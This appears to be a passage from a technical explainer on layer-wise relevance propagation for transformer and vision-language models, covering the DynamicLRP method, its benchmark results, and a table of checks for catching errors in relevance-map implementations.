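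A patent covers LRP, and the licence terms on LXT's page allow free use only for personal and scientific purposes.

### DynamicLRP

LXT needs new code for each model family. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) avoids this with DynamicLRP, which has rules for basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. PyTorch records these operations in a graph when it tracks gradients, so DynamicLRP can follow the graph without any change to the model.

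One implementation of layer-wise relevance propagation has rules for 47 operations, which covered all but about 25 of 31,465 graph nodes (99.92%) from 15 architectures. One of the models was DePlot, which converts images of charts into text. But coverage means only that a rule exists for a node, and the accuracy tests used image classifiers and text models.

PyTorch's computation graph stores only the values that ordinary gradients need. In an addition, c = a + b, both derivatives are 1, so PyTorch stores neither a nor b. DynamicLRP needs both values to divide the relevance of c between them. It marks the addition with a "promise", continues backward until it finds stored values, recomputes a and b from them, and then passes on the delayed relevance.

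Lee and Millan Arias split the relevance at an addition a + b between the two terms according to their absolute values. As with residual connections, this can turn evidence against an answer into support for it. The modified-gradient version of LRP keeps the signs and doesn't need the values of a or b.

In a removal test on the image classifier VGG16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and a specialized implementation scored 1.69. The two were about equal on a vision transformer. On SQuAD v2, the token DynamicLRP scored highest was part of the correct answer 93.70% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 95.06% for Flan-T5-large. AttnLRP had reached a similar 94%, but on the larger Flan-T5-XL, so the results are not directly comparable. The paper describes DynamicLRP as practical for models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, while the smaller LLaVA-1.5 has 7 billion.

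### Checks that catch errors

A faulty program can still draw a convincing heat map, so it is worth testing the numbers first:

| Check | Expected result | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the logits with and without the LRP changes | Identical apart from rounding | A change also affects the forward pass |
| Look at the gradient at the visual positions after the last block | Exactly zero | Wrong layer, or logits from several positions |
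| Add up the LRP scores in each layer | The logit, for CP-LRP without biases | A missing or repeated rule |
| Explain "blue" instead of "Red" | A different map | The code ignores the target token |
| Run two equivalent implementations | The same map apart from rounding | An error in one of them |

The first check would catch a mistake that can come from following LXT's documentation. Its example RMSNorm layer subtracts the mean, which LayerNorm does but RMSNorm doesn't. Copying the example into Vicuna would change the model's answers as well as the map.

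To compute the sum, we multiply every entry of the residual stream by its modified gradient and add up the products over all positions, including text positions. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that the total equals the logit only when all biases are zero, so we set any biases to zero for this test. AttnLRP also loses relevance at the softmax, but its total should stay the same across each feed-forward block. If it doesn't, the program may have failed to halve the gradient at the gate. The sum can't detect that we traced the wrong position, such as the full stop, because the scores for that position also add up to a logit.

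Two target tokens can correctly have similar maps. For example, "red" and "blue" both depend on finding the bus. We should therefore compare the raw scores before rescaling. Identical raw scores would be suspicious for Grad-CAM, relevancy propagation or LRP, but rollout gives the same map for every token by design.

We can compare implementations by running AttnLRP with a fused kernel and with ordinary attention, or by using LXT's older version, which applies the LRP rules explicitly. A short prompt and 32-bit numbers make it easier to tell real differences from rounding errors. The older version starts the backward pass with the logit, while the newer one starts with 1. Starting the newer version with a logit of 18 would make every score 18 times too large. Rescaling would hide this error in a single map, but a map that combines several answer tokens would give too much weight to those with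 large logits.
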